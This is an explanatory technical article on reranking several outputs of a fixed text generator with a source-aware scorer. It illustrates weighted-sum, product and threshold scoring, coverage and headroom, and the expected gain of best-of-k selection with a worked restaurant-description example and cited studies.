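# What reranking with a source-aware scorer can and cannot repair in a fixed generator's output

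## A fixed generator, several candidates and a scorer that reads the source

In text generation, reranking means having a language model write several outputs for one input and then choosing among them in a separate scoring step. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. Reranking is used in translation, summarization, chat assistants and programs that turn database entries into sentences.

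The most common form of reranking is best-of-k sampling, which many papers write as best-of-n. The generator, the model that writes, produces k outputs for a source, the input that the outputs must be faithful to. These outputs form the candidate set. A scorer gives each candidate a number, and the system returns the candidate with the highest number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this as sampling y₁ to y_N for a prompt x and returning the y with the largest r(x, y), where r is a model that predicts how good an answer y is for x.

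*The E2E Dataset* (2017) introduced more than 50,000 restaurant descriptions, which crowd workers wrote from inputs listing three to eight attributes each. Suppose a generator receives an input in that format with four facts: the name is Aromi, the food is Italian, the area is riverside, and the place is family-friendly. The generator produces four candidates.

| Candidate | Text | Checked against the source |
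|---|---|---|
| A | Aromi is a family-friendly place for Italian food. | Omits the riverside |
| B | Aromi is a family-friendly place for Italian food on the riverside. | Complete and fluent |
| C | Aromi is a family-friendly place for cheap Italian food on the riverside. | States all four facts, adds "cheap" |
| D | Aromi has the food Italian and the area of it is riverside and it is family-friendly. | Complete but clumsy |

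Anyone who compares the candidates with the source will keep B. The scorer is meant to select it automatically.

### Why one source yields different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these logits into probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives only one output per source. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same source can choose different tokens at any step, and everything after that may differ too.

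A setting called temperature controls how often the generator picks less likely words. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of generation methods, explains that the system divides all logits by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. Suppose that at temperature 1, after "Aromi is a family-friendly place for", the generator gives "Italian" a probability of 80% and "cheap" 20%. The odds are four to one, and one run in five will produce "cheap". At 0.5 the odds become sixteen to one and the share falls to about 6%. At 2 they shrink to two to one, and a third of the runs contain the invented price. Near zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which eliminates candidate C along with all other variation.

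Beam search also produces a list. It keeps the K most probable beginnings of an output, extends each by every possible next token, keeps the K most probable results, and repeats until the outputs are finished. According to the survey, searching for the most probable text can limit diversity. This makes reranking less useful, because four beams may word the output differently but all leave out the same information. The candidates can also come from more than one model. Farinhas, Li and Martins (2024), in *Reranking Laws for Language Generation*, define a generator-reranker system whose candidates can come from sampling, beam search or an ensemble of different systems.

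The number of candidates and the sampling settings vary a good deal between papers. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on translation, draws four candidates at temperature 0.6, while *REWIND* (2026), on reasoning problems, draws ten at temperature 1. The system in *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026) collects 17 candidates for each segment of audio: two greedy outputs, based on different ways of splitting the recording, and 15 samples. Some commercial models give users less control. Claude Sonnet 5 has dropped the sampling settings, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, so anyone who wants several candidates has to call it repeatedly and accept whatever variation results.

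### Why people rerank instead of retraining

An alternative to reranking is to improve the generator until its average output is good. In *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*, Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023) contrast using ranked outputs to train the model further with leaving the model unchanged and picking the best sample afterwards.

Best-of-k is often the only option, because it doesn't require access to the model's weights, which people who use a model through a company's interface don't have. Some companies have sold retraining as a service, but that option is shrinking. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organizations on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the underlying base model. A scorer outside the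 generator can be reused with the next model, although it may not work as well there.

Requirements also change faster than anyone can retrain the generator. If the restaurant site decides that descriptions must never mention price, an engineer can add that rule to the scorer in an afternoon. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (2024) found eight papers that used rankers to make generated text more faithful to its input. It describes the strategy as generating extra candidates and then reranking them by criteria that training did not explicitly optimize.

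Reranking adds compute to every request, since generating k candidates takes roughly k times as much as generating one. Retraining takes a lot of compute once, then adds little per output, so it can take less overall for a service with heavy traffic. The k needed can also be large. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* cites an experiment in which best-of-k was competitive with a model trained on human preferences, but with k at 1,024.

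### What the scorer reads

A source-aware scorer is a function of the source x and the candidate y, and it uses no reference answer. Common notation hides the dependence on the source. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* gives a general definition of best-of-N that writes the score as v(y), a function of the candidate alone, whereas Liu and colleagues write r(x, y). Whether the scorer takes x as an input determines which errors it can catch in the Aromi set.

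A source-blind fluency score, such as the probability that a language model trained on restaurant reviews assigns to each sentence, will rank D last, even though D is one of the two candidates that got every fact right. Among A, B and C, it provides no basis for choosing B. C isn't penalized, because "cheap Italian food" is an ordinary phrase. A may even score higher than B, because B repeats A word for word and then adds "on the riverside", and every added word multiplies the total probability by a number below one. Dividing by length reduces this bias toward short outputs, but the score still doesn't account for the source's request for a riverside. *Generate, Filter, and Rank* (2019) makes the same point about dialogue systems, where it says that statistical rerankers cannot capture semantic correctness without conditioning on the goal and its arguments.

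The generator's own probability for a candidate is a borderline case. It technically counts as source-aware because it is conditioned on the source, and it takes almost no extra computation, but it has the weakness that the model is grading its own output. *REWIND* ranks its ten samples this way, by average log-probability per token. In *GRRM*, a separately trained scorer chose better translations than the generator's log-probability did on all the datasets tried. *SCATR* (2026), which studies selection for reasoning and code, reports that confidence measures of this kind often do little better than a random pick, because models are overconfident in wrong answers and underconfident in right ones.

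A reference-based metric compares the candidate with sentences that people wrote for the same input. The E2E collection averages 8.1 such references per input, which makes it convenient for testing systems. In deployment there are no references, because an input that already had a human-written description wouldn't need a generator. References can also include facts that are not in the input. One E2E input quoted in *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) describes a cheap English pub near a café, and its human-written reference mentions "delicious Tuscan Beef" at £10.50. The input contains neither the dish nor the price, so a metric that rewards overlap with this reference gives credit for invented facts.

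A system can also choose by agreement among the candidates. When answers are short, as in arithmetic, it can sample many solutions and return the most common answer, which is called majority voting or self-consistency. Minimum Bayes risk decoding generalizes this to longer text by measuring the similarity between every pair of candidates and returning the one with the highest average similarity to the rest. If the measure gives 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to majority voting, as *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) points out. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates, from six pairs for four candidates to 4,950 for a hundred. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) calls this a serious bottleneck.

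Jain and colleagues use three short programs to show why agreement can work even when most candidates are wrong. The task is to delete from one string every character that occurs in a second string and return the result as a string. One program deletes the right characters but returns a list, another returns a string but deletes nothing, and the third does both correctly. Each required property holds in two of the three programs. The correct program agrees with each of the others on one property, so it scores two, while each faulty program scores one. Picking the highest score therefore selects the correct program without using the task description.

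The Aromi set behaves similarly. The candidates differ factually in whether they mention the riverside and whether they mention a low price. If we add up pairwise agreements on these two points, B and D score four each and A and C score two each. Similarity of wording would then favor B over D. But suppose the generator tends to call Italian restaurants cheap, and the set consists of B and three variants of C. Each C variant then scores five and B scores three, so agreement selects a candidate with the invented price. A scorer that compares each candidate with the four listed facts still selects B, however many times the generator repeats its mistake. Agreement measures what the generator tends to write, so it is useful evidence of correctness only when the generator's errors vary from one candidate to another.

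Papers use the same name for different methods, so a reader has to check what the scorer takes as input. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) uses "best-of-N" for picking the answer closest to the center of the candidate set, which is a form of agreement. *GRRM* uses it for choosing by the generator's log-probability. In search engines, "reranking" means reordering retrieved documents by their relevance to a query. That scorer also reads two texts, the query and a document, but the document existed before the query and was not written to state a given list of facts.

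Early systems could use source-blind rankers because their generators were built by hand. Reranking began in parsing and speech recognition, and in 1998 Langkilde and Knight's *Generation that Exploits Corpus-Based Statistical Knowledge* applied a version of it to text generation. Its system, Nitrogen, used a grammar to pack many renderings of one meaning into a network of words, then used word-pair statistics to pick the most fluent path. Three years later, Walker, Rambow and Rogati's *SPoT* combined the things a travel-booking system needed to say into up to 20 random sentence plans per turn and chose one with a ranker trained on human ratings. Every plan contained all the required content by construction, so nothing like candidate A could occur. Neural generators did not guarantee this, so *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2015)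 sampled many sentences and heavily penalized slot error rate in the reranking score. Slot error rate is the number of missing and redundant facts as a share of the facts requested, so A and C would each have a rate of one in four. Learned scorers followed, including *PairReranker* (2022), which encodes the source together with two candidates and learns to pick the better one. Most current best-of-k systems use a language model as the scorer, and the scorer in the speech paper above takes in the audio itself along with the instructions and the candidates.

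### Oracle choice, coverage and headroom

Even a perfect scorer can only choose from the candidates in the set. The oracle choice is the best of those candidates, B in the example. Identifying it requires the right answer or a human judgment, so it can be used to evaluate scorers but not deployed as a method.

Coverage is the share of sources for which the candidate set contains at least one acceptable output. The Aromi source is covered because B is acceptable. If the generator had returned only A and C, the source would be uncovered, and no scorer could have selected an acceptable output. Coverage depends on what counts as acceptable. A site that tolerates clumsy prose would also accept D, and its coverage would be higher. Drawing more candidates can raise coverage but cannot lower it. However, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that this improves the final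 answers only if the candidates are diverse enough and the selector is reliable.

Headroom is the gap in quality between a typical candidate and the oracle choice. If we assign the four sentences invented quality values of 0.6 for A, 1.0 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.7 for D, a random pick averages 0.7 and the oracle choice scores 1.0, so the headroom is 0.3. The fluency scorer, which rejects D and picks evenly among the other three, also averages 0.7, so it gains nothing over a random pick. If all four candidates had been near copies of B, the headroom would have been close to zero and the choice of scorer would hardly have mattered.

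Walker and colleagues measured all three quantities on 100 inputs, with two judges rating every sentence plan from 1 to 5. For 97% of the inputs, at least one plan was rated 4 or better. The best plan for each input averaged 4.82 and a random one 2.76, a headroom of 2.06 points. The ranker's choices averaged 4.56, capturing about 87% of that headroom. Conditions were favorable, since the random plans varied widely in quality and the ranker was trained on the same two judges' ratings of plans for other inputs.

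Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a far lower captured share, called "recovery", of 21%. The test used 5,000 chatbot prompts with four answers each, and the language model GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 distinct scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score in 67% of comparisons, which left much of the choice to chance.

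## How quality and constraint terms are combined into one score

In the Aromi set, A omits the riverside, C includes an invented price and D is clumsy. A scorer has to reflect these different faults in one number per candidate. Engineers usually write a separate term for each concern. A quality term rises with a graded property such as fluency or closeness in meaning. A constraint term lowers a candidate's score or rejects the candidate if it breaks a requirement that a program can check, such as "state these four facts and no others". Published systems add the terms, multiply them, or use the constraints as a filter and rank the remaining candidates.

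### Weighted sums

*Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, by Tsung-Hsien Wen and colleagues, uses this score:

R = −(F_f + F_b + λ · ERR)

F_f is the cost of a sentence under the generator, a number that rises as the sentence becomes less probable. F_b is the cost under a second network, which the researchers trained to produce sentences backward, from the last word to the first. The generator chooses each word from the words before it, although some sentence forms depend on what comes later, and the backward network makes up for this. ERR is the slot error rate from the previous section:

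ERR = (p + q) / N

Here p is the number of missing facts, q the number of redundant ones and N the number of facts in the source. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much an error lowers the score. Because of the minus sign, smaller penalties give a higher R, and the candidate with the highest R is chosen. A candidate that called the food French would lack one fact and add another, so its ERR would be 2/4.

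Wen and colleagues set the weight λ by hand to "a large value". *Sequence-to-Sequence Generation for Spoken Dialogue via Deep Syntax Trees and Strings* (Dušek and Jurčíček, 2016) gives a weight of 100 for a similar system, TGen. TGen's reranker uses a classifier to predict which facts a candidate states, out of those seen in training. It then subtracts 100 from the candidate's log-probability for each fact on which the prediction and the source disagree. A gap of 100 in log-probability means that one sentence is about 10⁴³ times as probable as another. The sentences averaged about 13 tokens, so differences in fluency almost never get that large. In practice, the reranker sorts candidates by their number of disagreements and uses probability only to break ties.

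Dušek and Jurčíček counted 32 factual errors in a sample of 42 outputs when TGen took the most probable sentence from a beam of 100, and 19 when it used the reranker. A heavier penalty would hardly have helped, because the penalty already outweighed every other term in the score. The remaining errors must come from sentences that the classifier misread or from beams without an error-free candidate.

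### Products

Juraska, Karagiannis and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Ensemble Model with Slot Alignment for Sequence-to-Sequence Natural Language Generation*, multiply the generator's own probability score by a factor that measures how well the facts match:

s_align = N / ((N_u + 1)(N_o + 1))

N is again the number of facts in the source. N_u is the number of those facts that the slot aligner, a matching program, cannot find in the text, and N_o is the number of facts in the text that are not in the source. Adding 1 to each count prevents division by zero. For the Aromi source, N is 4. A lacks one fact and gets 4/(2 × 1) = 2, C adds one fact and gets 4/(1 × 2) = 2, and B and D each get 4/(1 × 1) = 4.

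The other factor breaks the tie between B and D. Suppose a fluency term between 0 and 1 is 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and C, and 0.3 for D. The products are then 1.8 for A, 3.2 for B, 1.6 for C and 1.2 for D, so B clearly ranks first.

This formula penalizes errors differently from ERR. One omission halves the score and two reduce it to a third, but one omission and one invention reduce it to a quarter. ERR penalizes both pairs equally. The product also works only with positive numbers. Log-probabilities are negative, so multiplying them by s_align would rank the complete sentences last. For example, −10 × 4 is less than −10 × 2.

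Juraska and colleagues pooled the ten best candidates from each of three generators and ranked them by the product. On the validation data, the pooled system got 0.087% of the facts wrong, less than any of the generators alone. On the test data, its error rate was 0.965%, while one generator alone had a rate of 0.253%. The pool included that generator's candidates, so the scorer ranked worse sentences above better ones. Either the aligner missed some errors, or the probability factor outweighed them. The second is plausible because a sentence whose score is halved for an error can still outrank a correct one if it is ten times as probable.

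### Prompt-and-Rerank

Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and Jurafsky (2022), in *Prompt-and-Rerank*, used a product for style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in another style without changing its content. They took language models off the shelf, from GPT-2-Small with 117 million parameters to GPT-J with 6 billion, and gave them a prompt with four examples. In the sentiment experiments, where the models had to turn positive reviews into negative ones or the reverse, beam search supplied three candidates per source. The score was

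similarity × style strength × fluency

The score is derived from the probability of a candidate given the source and the target style, which is proportional to the joint probability of all three. That joint probability splits into the probability of the source given the candidate, the probability of the style given the candidate, and the probability of the candidate itself. The system replaces the first with BERTScore, which compares two texts through numerical representations of their words. For the second, it inserts the candidate into a sentence of the form "The following text is …" and compares the probabilities that another model, RoBERTa, gives to "positive" and "negative" in the gap. It uses GPT-2-Large to estimate the third.

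When GPT-J was prompted to make positive Yelp reviews negative, its most probable output had negative sentiment 81% of the time. Choosing among three candidates by the product of their similarity and style scores raised this to 87%. Adding fluency as a third term lowered it to 79%, below the rate without reranking, although the chosen texts then overlapped slightly more with human rewrites. On this positive-to-negative task, the two-term product achieved the new sentiment more often than the three-term product with all seven generators, on both Yelp and Amazon reviews. The paper's main results come from the two-term version.

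GPT-J's 87% was close to the scores of the best systems trained for the task at the time. A model with 137 billion parameters reached 93%, but its outputs shared much less wording with the human rewrites. The paper also reports a jump from 63% to 87% for GPT-2-XL, which is harder to trust. The Yelp baseline used for that comparison matches the Amazon baseline in all eight figures, so one row is probably a copy of the other.

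Suzgun and colleagues point out that their fluency term penalizes long texts and rare words. Another possible reason it did harm is that the factor with the widest range of ratios has the most influence on a product. BERTScores of 0.95 and 0.85 differ by a factor of 1.1, and style probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 differ by a factor of nine, but one extra word with a probability of 1% changes the probability of the whole text by a factor of 100. Multiplying the three raw numbers therefore comes close to ranking by text probability alone. The derivation would justify equal weights if all three factors were probabilities from one consistent model, but BERTScore is not a probability.

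### When a sum and a product choose differently

The table applies both methods to the Aromi set with the fluency values from above. The sum here is fluency minus λ · ERR.

| Candidate | Fluency | s_align | Product | ERR | Sum, λ = 1 | Sum, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (omits riverside) | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.65 | −1.6 |
| B (complete, fluent) | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C (adds "cheap") | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.55 | −1.7 |
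| D (complete, clumsy) | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

B ranks first in every column that combines the terms. If the generator had not produced B, the product would return A, because A is three times as fluent as D and its one error only halves its score. The sum would return D with λ = 10 and A with λ = 1, with the switch at λ = 2.4. Whether the restaurant site gets an incomplete sentence or an awkward one therefore depends on how heavily the score penalizes errors, not just on whether it adds or multiplies the terms.

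A logarithm turns a product into a sum, so some published scores that add their terms are equivalent to products. The costs in the formula of Wen and colleagues are essentially negative log-probabilities. Undoing the logarithm gives two probabilities multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the number of errors. This product differs from the score of Juraska and colleagues mostly in the size of the factor. The first omission divides their score by two, whereas each error in TGen divides the exponentiated score by about 10⁴³.

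The two forms differ more when a system adds raw scores that all run from 0 to 1. For example, the source might be "The service was slow" and the instruction might be to make it positive. An unchanged copy might get 1.0 for similarity and 0.1 for style, while "The service was fairly quick" might get 0.6 and 0.45. The copy has the higher sum, 1.1 to 1.05, even though it ignores the instruction, while the rewrite has the higher product, 0.27 to 0.1. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) says the problem with a weighted sum is that it treats all gains as "mutually compensatory".

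Multiplying scores has its own weakness, since one mistaken zero makes the total zero. Two papers from 2026 limit this effect. Both use their scores to train models, but the same arithmetic applies to picking a candidate. *FACES* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores emotional-support replies on five dimensions. It averages the three that concern understanding the user, then multiplies the average by a score for the support strategy and a score for the reply itself. A misjudged emotion therefore lowers the average somewhat, while a useless reply brings the total close to zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which deals with reasoning, multiplies by factors of the form 1 − λr, where r is the share of reasoning steps with a given flaw and λ is below 1, so no single flaw can bring the score to zero.

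### Thresholds first, ranking second

Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, filter before they rank. Their system, CAVE-ABSA, edits product reviews so that the opinion about one feature flips and everything else stays the same. "The battery lasts all day, but the screen is dull" should become "The battery drains quickly, but the screen is dull". The system discards every candidate that fails a hard requirement and ranks the others by

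S = λ₁P_flip + λ₂P_keep + λ₃S_sem + λ₄S_flu + λ₅S_edit + λ₆S_struct − λ₇C

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| P_flip | Probability, from a sentiment classifier, that the opinion about the chosen feature is now the opposite one |
| P_keep | Average probability that the opinions about the other features are unchanged |
| S_sem | Similarity of the two sentences' embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning) |
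| S_flu | Fluency according to a language model |
| S_edit | One minus the share of the sentence that changed |
| S_struct | Overlap between the relations of meaning in the two sentences, leaving out the edited part |
| C | 1 if the candidate contradicts itself, otherwise 0 |

The λs are weights. The hard requirements are minimum values for flipping, keeping, similarity and fluency, a limit on the size of the edit, and C = 0. "The trackpad is poor and smooth" fails the C = 0 requirement, however well it scores elsewhere. Every candidate that meets the requirements has C = 0, so the last term of the sum never affects the ranking. High values can still offset a low one if a score is an average. If a review mentions four other features and the edit ruins one of them, P_keep could be the mean of 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, which is 0.8 and might pass.

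The filter matters a good deal. When Rafiuddin and colleagues removed the contradiction check, the share of candidates surviving rose from 68.9% to 74.5%, and contradictions among the survivors rose from 4.6% to 13.8%. When they removed the check on other features, the share of edits that flipped the target opinion rose slightly, from 92.4% to 94.1%, but the share that left the other opinions unchanged fell from 91.1% to 69.6%.

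Sometimes no candidate passes the filter. If the Aromi set contained only A and C, a filter requiring ERR = 0 would return nothing, while the product and the sum would both return A with no indication that the riverside was missing. CAVE-ABSA has no fallback, and its ranking step receives an empty list. That does little harm when building a dataset, since the researchers can skip the review, but a chatbot has to respond. With four candidates per source, each passing 68.9% of the time independently, all four would fail for about 1% of sources. The real share is probably higher, because when a review is hard to edit, all its candidates tend to fail together.

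One fallback is to return the candidate that comes closest to passing. *HoloCosm* (2026), which selects small subsets of benchmark questions, ranks selections that meet its constraint ahead of those that don't, and orders the failures by the size of the violation. Under this rule A and C tie, and fluency would break the tie in favor of A. A sum with a very large λ produces the same order, so a filter with this fallback and a heavily weighted sum are nearly the same method. The filter has the advantage of detecting when the returned candidate has failed, so the system can attach a warning or try something else.

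A hard threshold also needs a more accurate check than a penalty does. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, tested the TGen classifier as a detector of faulty sentences. On TGen's restaurant descriptions, it caught every faulty one, but only 11.6% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. A filter built on it would discard mostly good text. The classifier can still be useful as a penalty, because a false alarm that lowers the scores of all candidates for a source equally does not change their order.

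*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses a softer filter. It sets the whole score to zero if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more. Allowing one partial success leaves room for small grading errors.

### Where single terms go wrong

Each term measures something narrower than its name suggests. Suppose a fifth candidate reads "Aromi is not a family-friendly place, but it serves Italian food on the riverside." A keyword search for "family-friendly" will find it, along with the other three facts, so s_align will be 4. The ERR of Wen and colleagues has a related gap. It matches placeholders such as the restaurant's name exactly, and the paper states that it cannot handle yes-or-no facts.

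Dušek and Kasner replaced keywords with a language model that predicts whether one text follows from another. Their method checks whether each fact in the source follows from the candidate, which reveals omissions, and whether the candidate follows from all the facts together, which reveals invented content. In principle, this catches a misplaced "not", but it can also reject good paraphrases. For example, it counted "adult-only" as an error for a restaurant that the source listed as not family-friendly.

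Such checks are less accurate on more varied text. In the same comparison, the keyword aligner of Juraska and colleagues classified all of TGen's outputs correctly, but only 76.5% of human-written descriptions, where it caught just over half of the faulty ones. The language-model check's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 70.0%. Current generators produce more varied text than TGen did, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to the checks' accuracy on their output. Dušek and Kasner also describe the aligner as checking only whether the requested facts are present. Used that way, it would miss "cheap" in candidate C and score it 4, the same as B.

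The text most similar to the source is the source itself, so a scorer that used similarity alone would always choose an unchanged copy if the candidates included one. In Suzgun and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2-Small often copied its input, and even after reranking by similarity and style, only 14% of its rewritten positive Yelp reviews came out negative. Copying doesn't always show up in the metrics. On a grammar-correction test, returning the sentences uncorrected scored 37.2, and only GPT-J, at 40.0, did better. The style term must be strong enough to outweigh the advantage of copying, which is possible only if the candidates include a real rewrite.

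The probability of a whole text favors short candidates, as the comparison of A and B in the previous section showed. The usual remedy is to divide the log-probability by a factor that grows with length at a rate set by an exponent. Suppose A has eight words and a log-probability of −8, while B has eleven words and a log-probability of −9.8. With an exponent of 0.6, the shorter A still scores higher, but with 1.0 the complete B does. Juraska and colleagues found that 0.6 worked best for restaurants, 0.9 for televisions and 1.0 for laptops, so even the length correction has to be adjusted for each topic.

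A penalty for short text can also backfire. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on turning images of pages into text, combines 34 scores and penalties but doesn't penalize short outputs directly, because such a penalty can rank an empty output above one that contains half the page. A likely reason is that an empty output has no formatting or layout mistakes, so it avoids most of the other penalties. The report instead multiplies the content scores by a length factor, so text that is far too short loses the credit for its correct content.

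A scorer that is faithful to the source does not correct the source's errors. Suppose Aromi has moved to the city center but the database still lists the riverside. A candidate that happens to give the true location lacks one requested fact and adds one that was not requested, so its s_align is 4/(2 × 2) = 1, lower than that of any sentence in the original set. This low score is consistent with Dušek and Kasner's definition of a correct text as one that mentions all the input facts and only those.

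### How the weights are set

Setting a weight by hand takes no data, and it works well when the designer knows which errors are worse than others. TGen's weight of 100 puts factual errors ahead of fluency, and any other large number would have done the same. Setting weights by hand is much harder when the terms have to trade off, as similarity and style do. The designer then has to know how many points of one are worth a point of the other, and how much each score typically varies between candidates. A product with no visible weights still weights its factors, because it gives each an exponent of 1, and an exponent in a product has the same effect as a weight in a sum of logarithms.

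Tuning sets λ from examples instead of the designer's judgment. An engineer collects sources that weren't used to build the system, generates candidates for each, and has people mark the best one. A program then tries many values of λ and keeps the one that most often leads to the same choices. In the Aromi set without B, a judge's preference for D over A shows only that λ should be above 2.4. Narrowing the range takes many such comparisons, with errors of different severity. If an automatic metric replaces the judges, the weights will also reflect that metric's errors. Tuning also assumes that future sources and candidates will resemble those used for tuning. A new generator with more evenly spread probabilities can shift the balance between the terms even if λ stays the same.

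Thresholds need the same care. Ren and colleagues chose the cutoff for their image-matching score, 0.60, on validation data. *HoloCosm* derives its cutoff from the options. It draws 128 random selections and requires a ranking error no higher than that of the best quarter. A relative cutoff adapts to hard and easy cases, but it doesn't guarantee any absolute level of quality. If every Aromi candidate invented a price, every candidate in the best quarter would still contain an invented price. Rafiuddin and colleagues don't publish the values of their seven weights or their thresholds, so nobody can reproduce their ranking from the paper alone.

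Before adding terms, many systems also rescale them, and this quietly changes the weights. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) compares the common methods for choosing among generated videos:

- A plain weighted sum keeps the original scales. It usually takes extensive tuning, and the weights may not suit every prompt.
- Replacing each score by its rank within the candidate set removes differences of scale, but it also discards how large the gaps were.
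- Min–max scaling stretches each term so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1, which makes it sensitive to outliers.
- Z-scores subtract an average and divide by the typical spread. Both figures usually come from earlier data, which may not match the current inputs.

Min–max scaling can distort the combined score, especially when there are few candidates. If three candidates have fluency scores of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, scaling turns those scores into 0, 0.5 and 1, and a difference that no reader would notice can outweigh a missing fact. The rescaled scores also depend on which other candidates are present, so adding one very clumsy sentence can reverse the ranking of two good ones.

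## Where the gain comes from

Walker and colleagues' ranker captured about 87% of the headroom, while the judge in Landesberg's test captured 21%. Most differences of this kind come from how much the candidates vary in quality, how closely the score follows quality, and how many candidates there are.

### When quality is a matter of degree

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a formula that connects the three. If people rated every output that a generator might write for one source, the ratings would have an average μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures their spread. The scorer's scores for the same outputs have a correlation ρ (rho) with the ratings, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. The proof assumes that ratings and scores jointly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the candidates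 are independent draws.

1. Convert each score to z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average score for this source.
2. Under a joint normal distribution, a candidate with the value z has an expected quality of μ + ρσz. If ρ is 0.5, a candidate whose score is two standard deviations above average is only one standard deviation above average in quality.
3. Best-of-k returns the candidate with the largest z. The other candidates' scores add no information about its quality, so its expected quality is μ + ρσe_k, where e_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution.

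The expected gain over a random candidate is therefore

gain = ρ · σ · e_k

Animal breeders use the same equation to predict how much a herd will improve if they breed only from the best animals. The table applies it to a generator whose output quality has a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale, and a scorer whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality.

| k | e_k | Gain with ρ = 0.5 | Gain of the oracle choice (ρ = 1) |
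|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 5.1 | 10.3 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 7.1 | 14.2 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 8.8 | 17.7 |

Going from two candidates to four adds 2.3 points, while going from eight to sixteen adds 1.7 points and takes eight more outputs instead of two. A new candidate changes the result only if it scores higher than all the earlier ones. The sixteenth candidate has a one in sixteen chance of doing so, and when it does, the margin is usually small because the score to beat is already high. Lee and colleagues show that e_k never exceeds √(2 ln k), which grows very slowly. From k = 8 to k = 1,024, the number of candidates grows 128-fold but the gain grows only 2.3-fold.

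A better scorer often helps more than a larger candidate set. At k = 8, raising the correlation ρ from 0.5 to 0.62 adds as much as doubling k. Lee and colleagues convert ρ into the share of pairs in which the scorer prefers the better candidate, which is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to two pairs in three. They compare a general language model, which is right on 61.5% of pairs, with their own trained scorer, which is right on 79.4%. Both were choosing between machine-learning programs. Under the formula, the weaker scorer needs 907 candidates to match what the stronger one achieves with eight. This comparison is an illustration and does not measure either system at those values of k. The two accuracies also come from different test sets.

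Real returns can shrink even faster than the formula predicts. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) drew up to 1,024 translations per sentence from Qwen2.5 models and chose among them with a quality-estimation metric, a learned score that needs the source but no reference translation. They measured the improvement with XCOMET, which compares the output with a reference. For English to Chinese, going from 1 to 8 candidates gave between 56% and 72% of the total improvement from 1 to 1,024 across four model sizes, compared with the 44% the formula predicts.

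One likely reason is that quality has a ceiling, whereas a normal distribution does not. Another is that the scorer may be good at telling poor translations from decent ones but bad at ranking the best. *Whether or Where?* (2026) gives a general formula that covers such cases by replacing the single number ρ with the average quality at each level of the score. As k grows, the result depends increasingly on the top of the score range. At k = 100, the top 1% of outputs by score determine about 63% of the expected value, so if quality falls in that range, increasing k can make the chosen output worse.

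### The correlation must hold among candidates for one source

In the formula, ρ applies to different outputs for the same source. Researchers often validate a scorer on outputs for many sources at once, which can give a much higher figure. Suppose every candidate answers a question about the capital of France well, and every candidate answers a question about an obscure tax rule badly. A scorer that gives 90 to every answer about France and 40 to every answer about tax will correlate strongly with quality overall, but because it gives all answers to the same question equal scores, choosing among them by score is no better than chance.

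Landesberg found this pattern in the chatbot data. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in quality and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. The judge's scores had a correlation with quality of 0.47 over all answers, but 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. In a further test, five judges scored answers to 500 prompts, again with four answers per prompt.

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of headroom captured |
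|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

These results fit the normal formula well. The oracle choice gains σe_k and the scorer's choice gains ρσe_k, so the captured share should equal ρ. For all five judges, the captured share is within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation, while the correlation over all answers overstates the share by 11 to 23 points.

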